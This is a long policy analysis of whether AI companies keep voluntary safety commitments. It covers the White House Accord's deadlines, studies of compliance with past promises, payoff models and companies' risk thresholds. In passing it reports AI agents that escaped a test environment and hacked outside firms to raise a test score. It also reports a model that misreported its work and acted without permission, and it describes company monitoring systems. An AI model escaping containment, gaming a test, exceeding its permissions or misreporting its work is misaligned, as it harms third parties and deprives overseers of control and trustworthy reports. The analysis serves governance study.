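An auditor is an improvement on P3P and Do Not Track, which had none. But TRUSTe's privacy seals did not indicate that a site's P3P policy was accurate, because TRUSTe did not routinely check the policies. An AI auditor could be just as little help if the company decides what the auditor may examine. The four layers also do not require the auditor's findings, which go to the board, to be published.

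### Five deadlines

The Accord gave no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
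| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and review its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The last item is weaker than the others because the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies only to "aim" for a board review by that date.

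Deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word. The Digital Advertising Alliance also had a deadline for honouring Do Not Track, and everyone could see when it passed. But these five deadlines are mostly for setting things up. A company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, before the auditor had looked at anything, and Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing. It could also meet the January deadline with very low standards, since "minimum internal standards" has no published definition.

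### Critics and defenders of the Accord

Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can define their own oversight. The December deadlines support his objection, because the companies now have to adopt standards by a set date but still seem to decide what those standards contain.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation efforts by big tech "a proven failure" in an interview reported in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She recalled that social media companies had also said, a decade earlier, that old laws did not fit their new technology and that they would police themselves. Khan wants Congress to legislate, as it did for railways, medicines and nuclear power. She was also sceptical of a newly disclosed FTC investigation into AI companies.

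P3P and Do Not Track would have been better evidence for Khan's conclusion than the general example she chose. But they don't prove it, because AdChoices shows that self-regulation can change how companies behave when someone checks on them. It is not yet known whether the Accord's auditors will do that checking.

Other critics thought the wording was too vague or the problem too large for promises to solve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center called for legal liability, regulation, and an end to the race that he believes drives developers to make unsafe decisions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned trusting so much in self-policing after a run of incidents in which models hacked into outside systems.

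The Accord's defenders describe it differently. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes him as treating the matter as settled. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called the Accord a start. Amodei added that AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia denied that safety and innovation were in conflict.

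Trump argued for self-policing on the grounds that the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to inspect them. This is a fair point about expertise, but it fits awkwardly with an agreement that relies on outside auditors. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Accord in many ways a positive step towards an industry standard but notes that other questions remain unanswered.

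### How the 2023 promises scored

The best evidence on compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper that researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford presented at a 2025 AI ethics conference. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied word for word from the text. For example, it splits the commitment on model weight security into three indicators, covering cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

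The researchers looked for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they did not or if the search found none.

The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, or four. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, so it had much less time than the others. The six highest scores, all 60% or more, belonged to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Membership may have helped, but these companies were also among the biggest developers and most were among the first to sign, so the study can't separate the effects of these factors.

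Companies scored especially poorly on the security of model weights. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple. The researchers note that this commitment made little sense for signatories that mostly do not develop models. They also accept that a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret.

A low score therefore doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and scored badly. The researchers still thought it fair to judge companies on what they had published, because the companies had made their promises so publicly and had often praised transparency.

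The scores could also be too generous. The researchers deliberately excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so companies got credit based on what they said about themselves. P3P policies were also self-reported, and many were wrong. Some of the indicators were also easy to satisfy. A large technology company, for example, would very likely have published something that counted as taking steps to "advance privacy".

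The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since many companies might have tested their models anyway. To help with this problem, the researchers recommended that future commitments be specific, suit the companies making them, and be followed about six months later by a public report on what each company had done. The Accord applies to a narrower group than the 2023 promises did, but it seems to fall short on specificity and public reporting.

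The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rates companies on safety more broadly. In December 2025 it graded eight companies, and the highest grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The grades cover matters such as planning for extreme risks, on which a company may have promised very little, so they are a better guide to how careful a company is than to whether it keeps its promises.

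### What outsiders cannot see

Public documents can show that a company has a policy, when it appeared and how the wording has changed, but they rarely show whether staff followed it. For example, on the day Trump announced the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's summary, the report drew on company emails that described a push for faster testing without appropriate security checks. OpenAI had the highest score in the study of the 2023 commitments. The emails concern a later period, so the score was not necessarily wrong, but the study would have missed such emails in any year because its method excluded leaks.

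By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and OpenAI and Meta had made similar disclosures. The companies' controls failed in these cases, but that doesn't show that any of them broke a promise, because before the Accord they had generally promised to test for such dangers, not that nothing would go wrong. Reporting the incidents is also closer to keeping the 2023 promises on openness than to breaking them.

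The Accord could change this, because it calls on companies to ensure that their models do not hack or gain access to systems "in unintended ways". A single incident would break that promise if it is about results, but if it is a promise to have controls, a company could have an incident and still claim that it had complied. The auditors will presumably have to decide which reading applies, a question similar to the old argument over what "track" meant.

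Outside testers can sometimes see more. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nolan notes that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, and that the institute had deliberately switched off some of the models' safeguards. Tests like these show what a model can do, but not whether its developer followed its own procedures.

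### Promises kept, delayed and rewritten

Companies kept some promises more or less on time. Most of the large American developers had published a framework by the Paris summit. The day before the Accord, OpenAI also halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, although that decision covered only one model and was made during intense public pressure.

Companies kept other promises late. xAI issued a draft framework for Paris, then took about six months to publish the revised version it had promised within three. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety information about three weeks later, saying the first release had been experimental. Sixty British lawmakers later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The dispute was partly about whether making an experimental version available to the public counts as releasing a model.

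Companies have also changed their promises. In 2018, after employees protested, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a more complicated geopolitical situation. Wildeford grants that the change may have had merit, but sees a wider pattern of companies making bold commitments while the public is watching and quietly retreating from them later.

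Safety frameworks have changed in similar ways. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do this only after confirming that the risks had changed, and would announce the decision publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful competitors carried on, and promised regular public reports on risk instead.

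These explanations are partly convincing. A policy written in 2023 could easily be wrong about the models of 2026, and a company that could never revise its framework would have good reason to keep it vague. Both companies also announced their changes openly, which is more honest than websites sending browsers made-up privacy codes. But competition was predictable when they made the original promises. A commitment to stop matters most when rivals do not stop, and in that situation OpenAI now allows itself an exception and Anthropic no longer promises to pause.

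Rewriting a promise also makes a company's record look better than it is. A company that lowers its standard before reaching a limit never breaks its policy, and a study that compares its conduct with the current text would find no violation. Anyone checking compliance therefore has to keep the old versions and ask whether the company did what it first promised.

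## When does it pay an AI company to keep a safety promise?

An AI company gains by keeping a safety promise when breaking it would hurt the company more. Keeping a promise can mean delaying releases, spending more on tests and security, and losing ground to rivals. OpenAI accepted such setbacks in 2026, when it paused some training and shelved a model it had planned to release. But it did so after a serious security incident, under heavy public pressure and with a strong model already on sale. A company loses more by keeping its promise when rivals don't take the same precautions, and the customers and investors who might reward it for being careful often can't tell whether it is.

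### What caution cost OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. Many other jobs had to wait until engineers had isolated them better from the internet. OpenAI wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

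Monitoring is a continuing expense. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being watched. That computing power could otherwise serve customers or train another model.

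At least some of the delay followed from a written promise. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming Astra model. It slowed development as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It later concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, as it explained in *Path to Astra*.

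The framework seems to have changed what OpenAI did, though GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement. OpenAI also judged for itself when the safeguards were good enough. An internal group advises the company's leaders on this, but they can reject its advice.

Of the things a company can lose by keeping a safety promise, competitive position is the hardest to measure. OpenAI says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). That is plausible, but OpenAI said so while asking rivals to accept shared limits, so it had a reason to stress the disadvantage.

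### What a company gets in return

A company gets some benefits only if it actually keeps its safety promise. A company that contains its models properly should have fewer incidents, and so spend less on repairs, investigations and emergency pauses.

Other gains depend on people believing that the company is careful. Business customers may trust it with their data, investors may consider it less risky, and legislators may feel less need for new laws. A company can get these gains, at least for a while, by appearing careful even if it isn't.

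A reader who commented on a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, argued that a company that breaks a promise may look hypocritical to regulators and its own employees, and may face claims that it misled customers or shareholders. The commenter also argued that large organisations find it easy to create teams and procedures but much harder to change them. The comment cites no cases, but the last point doesn't depend on outsiders noticing a broken promise, because once a company has a monitoring team, someone has to argue for getting rid of it.

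Pressure from staff is better documented. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. By September OpenAI was also dealing with resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Employees can see whether a company follows its own rules, and skilled researchers can leave for a rival. The history of P3P has no clear counterpart to this pressure from staff.

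The hope of avoiding legislation may be a less durable incentive. Interest in P3P faded as government pressure eased, and interest in AI safety commitments could fade the same way. Wildeford warns that reputation restrains companies only while governments and the public pay attention.

### How rivals change the sum

For AI, the payoff comparison used for the web standards needs one more term, *s*, which is what the company saves by complying, mainly through fewer incidents. As before, *b* is the gain from claiming to comply, *c* the cost of complying and *L* the expected penalty for a false claim. Complying is worth *b* + *s* − *c* and a false claim is worth *b* − *L*, so complying is the better choice when *s* + *L* is greater than *c*.

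The numbers below are invented, with *b* at 10 and *L* at 1 throughout.

| Situation | Comply | Claim falsely | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times (*s* = 3, *c* = 6) | 10 + 3 − 6 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Claim falsely |
| After a frightening incident (*s* = 6, *c* = 6) | 10 + 6 − 6 = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Comply |
| After an incident, but rivals don't slow down (*s* = 6, *c* = 10) | 10 + 6 − 10 = 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Claim falsely |

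An AI company could make a false claim without lying outright, by running fewer tests than its framework implies or running them too late to affect a release.

An incident raises *s* because the company then takes the danger more seriously. Rivals raise *c* because they win customers while the careful company waits. Wildeford calls this a prisoner's dilemma because everyone would be better off if all the companies were careful, but each can gain by being less careful than the others.

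The model leaves out harm to anyone but the developer. An accident could hurt millions of people and cost the developer only a fraction of the damage, so a company might rationally skip a precaution that would be well worth it for society. The model also leaves out the option of rewriting a promise, which costs a company less than breaking it.

### Clauses that let a company follow a rival

OpenAI's 2025 clause on rival releases covers the third situation. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". To do so, it would have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce its decision, judge that the adjustment would not add much to the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause may not last in this form, because OpenAI was revising the framework by August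 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The argument for such a clause is that one company's restraint may prevent little harm. If criminals can already use a rival's model to plan cyberattacks, withholding a similar model protects few people, and the company loses business to its rival. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause even if other companies did not. A stated exception may also be more honest than an absolute promise that the company would abandon under pressure.

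Critics of OpenAI's clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune (2025). The clause lets OpenAI decide whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable", although OpenAI would profit from finding them worse. Outsiders may not know enough about either company's safeguards to challenge the decision. And if every developer had the same clause, one developer's careless release would let all the others lower their safeguards to just above that developer's level.

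The strength of the argument for the clause probably depends on the type of danger. It is fairly strong for misuse, where a rival's model has already given criminals the help they wanted. It is weak for models that might escape their developers' control, because a rival's recklessness doesn't make a company's own poorly guarded model any less likely to break into someone else's systems.

### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

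The strongest evidence that safety standards can stop a launch is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had dropped a model that was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up something valuable. Zeff described the decision as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release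 over safety.

It is less clear that OpenAI was keeping a promise. The relevant commitments in its framework concern dangerous capabilities, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was its behaviour. In August OpenAI had announced that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which fits the decision better. But it did not say what evidence would be enough, so it could lower that standard privately.

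Other explanations are possible:

- **The model was a poor product.** Businesses don't want an assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, so ordinary quality control might have stopped the release.
- **Waiting was fairly cheap.** GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, and OpenAI expected its next models to be more capable still. By the end of November it had GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026).
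- **Computing power was short.** Siddiqui reported that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. There is no direct evidence that this affected the decision about GPT-6.1.
- **A release would have looked bad.** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. The Accord was also a day away.

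The company may also have been sincerely concerned about safety, alongside any of these reasons. In the terms of the model, holding back saved a lot and cost little, so a company with no special commitment to safety might have done the same. The episode is good evidence that safety tests can affect a launch, but only modest evidence that a company would keep a promise when doing so was expensive. A harder case would be an AI model that behaved well with customers and was expected to make large profits, but failed a safety test while a rival was ahead.

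OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The claim is plausible, but outsiders can rarely detect a delay unless the company has announced a release date or someone leaks one.

Anthropic may have come closer to meeting the harder test. On 30 November, about ten days after its stock market listing, it postponed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, according to 凤凰网. The timing makes the decision more impressive because investors generally dislike delays. But in August Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

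### Who could reward safety claims, and would they check?

Internet Explorer rewarded websites for claiming to protect privacy, without checking whether the claims were true. Nothing rewards AI safety claims as automatically, but several kinds of outsider could do something similar. The table is inferred from their positions and does not describe existing schemes.

| Who | Possible reward | Reason to check | Obstacle |
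|---|---|---|---|
| Government buyers | Contracts | They can demand access to a model before paying | They may care more about price or capability |
| Cloud providers | A place among the models they sell | A dangerous model could harm their systems or customers | Some own stakes in the developers they host |
| Insurers | Cheaper cover | They pay if a claim proves wrong | They have few past losses to learn from |
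| Stock-market investors | A higher share price | They lose money if a company hid a risk | They mostly see what the company publishes |

Governments come closest today to checking whether AI companies keep their safety promises, because US officials can examine some models before release. But the rules for that review are unpublished, and no public evidence shows that the government uses the results to decide who wins contracts.

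Insurers would have the clearest motive to check whether an AI company keeps its safety promises, since they would share the losses. They would probably be most useful for moderate accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. The worst disasters could cost more than any insurer could pay, so premiums would not reflect them.

Investors gained more influence over Anthropic when its shares began trading in November. A listed company that exaggerates its safety work risks claims that it misled shareholders. But shareholders may also reward it for releasing models quickly, and they can see a launch much more easily than they can judge a safety test.

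Rewarding safety claims without checking them would repeat Microsoft's mistake with Internet Explorer. As with P3P, a bigger reward would raise the payoffs from honest and false claims equally, so in ordinary times the payoff from a false claim would still be higher by 2.

If the buyer checks, with a 50% chance of catching a false claim and withholding the reward, then at the original reward of 10 a false claim is worth only 5 − 1 = 4, compared with 7 for complying. At a reward of 20, a false claim is worth 9 and complying is worth 17. With checking, a bigger reward therefore increases the advantage of honesty, here from 3 to 8, instead of just attracting more claims. This assumes that honest companies pass the check and that the checker can't be bought.

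A buyer or insurer without technical staff could require an outside assessment. OpenAI has begun letting four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing results. That is more than TRUSTe did before certifying sites with faulty P3P policies. But the assessors depend on OpenAI for access, and a customer who could refuse to buy would have more power than they do to insist on it.

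### Agreeing to slow down together

If competition makes caution expensive, one remedy is for all the companies to be cautious at once. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities, with safeguards required before each further step (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). According to 凤凰网, the two men complained that OpenAI increasingly had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies kept to the same standards. In the invented example, a working agreement would lower the cost of complying from 10 back to 6.

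OpenAI did not say exactly where the first limit should be or how a company would show that it was ready to pass it. Agreement may be difficult, as The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* had warned in October. Do Not Track is a discouraging precedent. W3C also brought competitors together to write shared rules, and they spent years arguing over what "tracking" meant. AI companies would also need a way to see whether the others were complying, or each would be tempted to cheat.

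OpenAI seems to doubt that companies can make voluntary standards work on their own. It has promised to work on them "with or without government support", but in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* it also asks governments for measures "that shift incentives" and for help with monitoring.

Competition law is another obstacle, since it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. The risk of being sued could discourage companies from talking to each other, or give a reluctant company an excuse not to.

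A government could remove that risk by exempting safety agreements from the law. But an exemption might also protect deals that have little to do with safety, such as rules that only the largest developers could afford to follow. A more limited remedy would be guidance from regulators on how companies may share test methods or incident reports.

Guidance would probably help less with an agreement to postpone releases. Such an agreement would relieve the most pressure from rivals, but it also looks the most like a cartel. Companies that want a joint delay may need a government to order it, and the delay would then no longer be voluntary.

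## Do AI companies mean the same thing by their risk thresholds?

To slow down together, AI companies would have to agree on when a model is dangerous enough to slow down for. They largely agree on which dangers to watch, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They disagree on how much danger is too much, how to measure it and what to do about it, so the same test result could delay a launch at one company and change nothing at another. Their thresholds are also vague, in some ways unavoidably because the science is young and in others by choice, and each company interprets its own terms.

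### Five frameworks on biological weapons

Help with making biological weapons is a fair basis for comparison because it is one of the best-studied risks. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) dates from 30 June, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* from April. Google also revised its framework in April, but the wording below comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which applied the previous version in November 2025. OpenAI's entry comes from its 2025 framework, which the company was revising by August.

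| Developer | Threshold | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Tests and arguments in a risk report, which the chief executive and a safety officer approve | Keep protections at least as strong as today's, including filters, access controls and security |
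| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help with known threats, beyond what 2021 tools offered (the "High" level) | Capability tests and advice from an internal group | No release until the risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
| Google DeepMind | "Meaningful uplift" that leads to additional expected harm "at a severe scale" | Early-warning tests, then a broader assessment | A decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
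| Meta | The model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario | The level of uplift | Measures that depend on that level |
| xAI | "Abuse potential", with dangerous capabilities as a separate category | Largely how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests | Measures aimed at the behaviour |

"Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using the model. Anthropic also has a higher threshold, for a model that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

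xAI's approach differs most from the others because a model can be very capable and still refuse to help. In a post about its Grok 4.6 model, xAI cited a score from the company LatchBio that combines two rates, how often a model refuses dangerous requests and how often it completes routine biology. The score is a harmonic mean, a kind of average that a low value pulls down sharply. If both rates count equally, a model that refuses every dangerous request but completes only 60% of the routine work scores 75%. A model that does all the routine work but refuses only 60% of the dangerous requests also scores 75%, although it is obviously the more dangerous of the two. xAI looks at the refusal rate separately as well, which partly solves the problem.

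### One test result, several answers

Suppose a company recruits 100 science graduates who know nothing about weapons and asks each to write a plan for producing a known pathogen. Half may use only the internet, while the other half may also use a new model with its refusals switched off. Experts check 20 critical steps in each plan. The internet group gets 8 steps right on average and the model group gets 12, but nobody gets all 20.

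- **Anthropic** would have to decide whether 12 steps instead of 8 is "significant" help. It could point to the 50% improvement, or to the fact that none of the plans would work. The answer might make little immediate difference, because the policy calls for protections that Anthropic already has. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group, lists these among the protections that Anthropic promises whatever its rivals do.
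- **OpenAI** could conclude that the model is below the High level, since no novice produced a working plan. But in August 2026 OpenAI treated a model as possibly Critical for hacking because it could not rule that out. By that standard the biology result might count as High, and OpenAI could not release the model until it had reduced the risk.
- **Google DeepMind** would need to estimate the expected harm. If 20 groups a year tried to make the weapon, the model raised each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.15%, and a success killed 100,000 people, the model would add 20 × 0.0005 × 100,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year. With two groups and 10,000 deaths per success, it would add 10. Google DeepMind calls its own harm estimates "highly uncertain".
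- **xAI** would learn about the model's abilities, but would still want to know how often the finished product refuses such requests.

Only OpenAI's framework clearly links the result to a delayed release, and only on the stricter reading. These outcomes are inferences from the frameworks' wording, since no company has published its decision on an identical test. Real tests are even harder to compare because they differ in their definition of a non-expert, the weapons they cover and their scoring methods.

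### How much help is "significant"?

The size of an uplift also depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose novices get 20% of the critical steps right without AI, and three successive models raise that to 30%, 40% and 50%. Each model adds only 10 points to the previous score, but the third adds 30 points compared with no AI. If companies always used the latest available models as the baseline, novices could become much more capable without any single model crossing a threshold.

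OpenAI avoids a moving baseline by fixing its own at 2021. Anthropic's higher threshold also has a fixed baseline, for which it suggests the best AI models of 2023. A company about to launch a model gains from a recent baseline and a demanding reading of "significant", because both make the model less likely to cross the threshold. The opposite choices benefit people exposed to the risk. Occasionally a company may prefer to cross the threshold, because announcing that its model is dangerously capable could impress investors.

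In 2013, the advertising industry similarly proposed counting web addresses, but not interest scores, as tracking data.

### Does use inside the company count as deployment?

OpenAI's promise about High models applies when it deploys them. If deployment means release to customers, staff could use such a model for months before the promise applied. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

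The narrow reading benefits developers because they can use their best models for research immediately. But it leaves out some serious risks. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, not a product, and a model that sabotaged its developer's research would do so from inside the company.

Anthropic's commitments cover internal models more fully. Its risk reports must include any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic decides this, so a slow decision delays the deadline.

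A definition of deployment that ignores internal use would favour the developers with the most capable unreleased models. The closest parallel in Do Not Track is the lenient treatment of first parties, which favoured companies with many popular services.

### Who is "external", and what is "adequate"?

The Accord calls for an independent external auditor. Anthropic's published criteria require the outsiders who review its risk reports to have expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships there. A trust that helps govern the company must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic also rules out reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on it and similar companies. Read literally, this rule would allow a firm that earned 90% of its revenue from AI developers.

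A loose definition of "external" benefits developers that want a sympathetic auditor and auditing firms that want the work. A strict definition would make the findings more believable, but few organisations both understand these systems and can do without the developers' money or access. In 2013, advertisers proposed a similarly incomplete separation, in which browsing records would be treated as partly anonymous even though companies kept the information needed to identify people.

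It is harder to tell whether companies mean the same thing by "adequate" safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives Anthropic's chief executive and its safety officer the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimized" leaves similar room for judgment. A critic of OpenAI's 2025 framework wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the safeguards against misuse pointed in good directions, but it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

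The level matters because a company can sincerely believe that its safeguards are adequate and be wrong. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, for 11 months. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it then revised its earlier assessment of the chemical and biological risk upward, though still to no higher than "low".

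An AI developer that judges how much protection is enough is in much the same position as the advertisers who told the Do Not Track group how much data they needed. The developer gains from a lenient standard because extra safeguards cost money and drive customers away if they block too many harmless requests.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The danger is that models could help to build better models so quickly that every other risk arrives before the safeguards do. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers it met if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" all of the following:

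1. AI capabilities improve at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help.
2. Automated research is plausibly responsible for much of the doubling.
3. The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

If computing power normally triples in a year and methods become three times as efficient, the two gains multiply to a factor of 9. At twice that rate of progress, one year would bring two years' gains, or a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

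Anthropic has revised this definition twice since it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of changes that the February wording could have meant doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In April it specified the rate of progress, and in July it excluded cases where AI only prevents a slowdown. For example, suppose progress would have fallen to a factor of 3 a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at a factor of 9. AI has doubled the rate compared with what would have happened, since 9 is 3 times 3, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before.

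Anthropic's reason for the July change is sensible, since a steady trend may continue, but the company was narrowing the definition as its models approached the threshold. In February it had written that ruling out that a model met an earlier version of the definition required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive filings for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company changed its position during the autumn. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had happened before, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall pace of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what current models had shown.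 The day before the announcement, it had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future pace.

Allowing companies to rely on expectations has a safety benefit. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has finished, so a company that waited for them might act too late. In the dispute over Anthropic's August risk report, for example, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but METR considered it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

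A forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. A forecast can justify an early warning, but another company could postpone its warning by forecasting slower progress.

The wording may also affect which duties apply. Anthropic guarantees external review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, which is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has, that guarantee may not yet apply. But Anthropic's separate list of plans for the threshold includes external review of risk reports, so the company would find it hard to defend skipping a review. The plans also include ambitious security research and detailed logging of AI development,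 but no automatic pause. Anthropic wrote in November that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

Google's thresholds for automated research also differ. Google listed both as not reached in its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. The two companies may be measuring different things, so this does not show that Anthropic is further ahead.

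### The case for loose terms

Companies have reasonable arguments for keeping their terms flexible. Microsoft expects to revise its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) significantly as the science improves. Anthropic used to list the exact controls it would need at future capability levels, but came to consider such lists "overly rigid".

Anthropic's first year under its original policy offers some support for that view. The company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some placeholder tests with better ones, which the policy arguably forbade without an amendment. It had also failed to design one set of tests around a required safety margin, because nobody could estimate the margin reliably. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also found that testing every three months pushed teams to run tests frequently when they could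 have been improving them. These are Anthropic's own accounts, but they show how a company can break a precise rule without making anyone less safe, and how it may learn little from following one.

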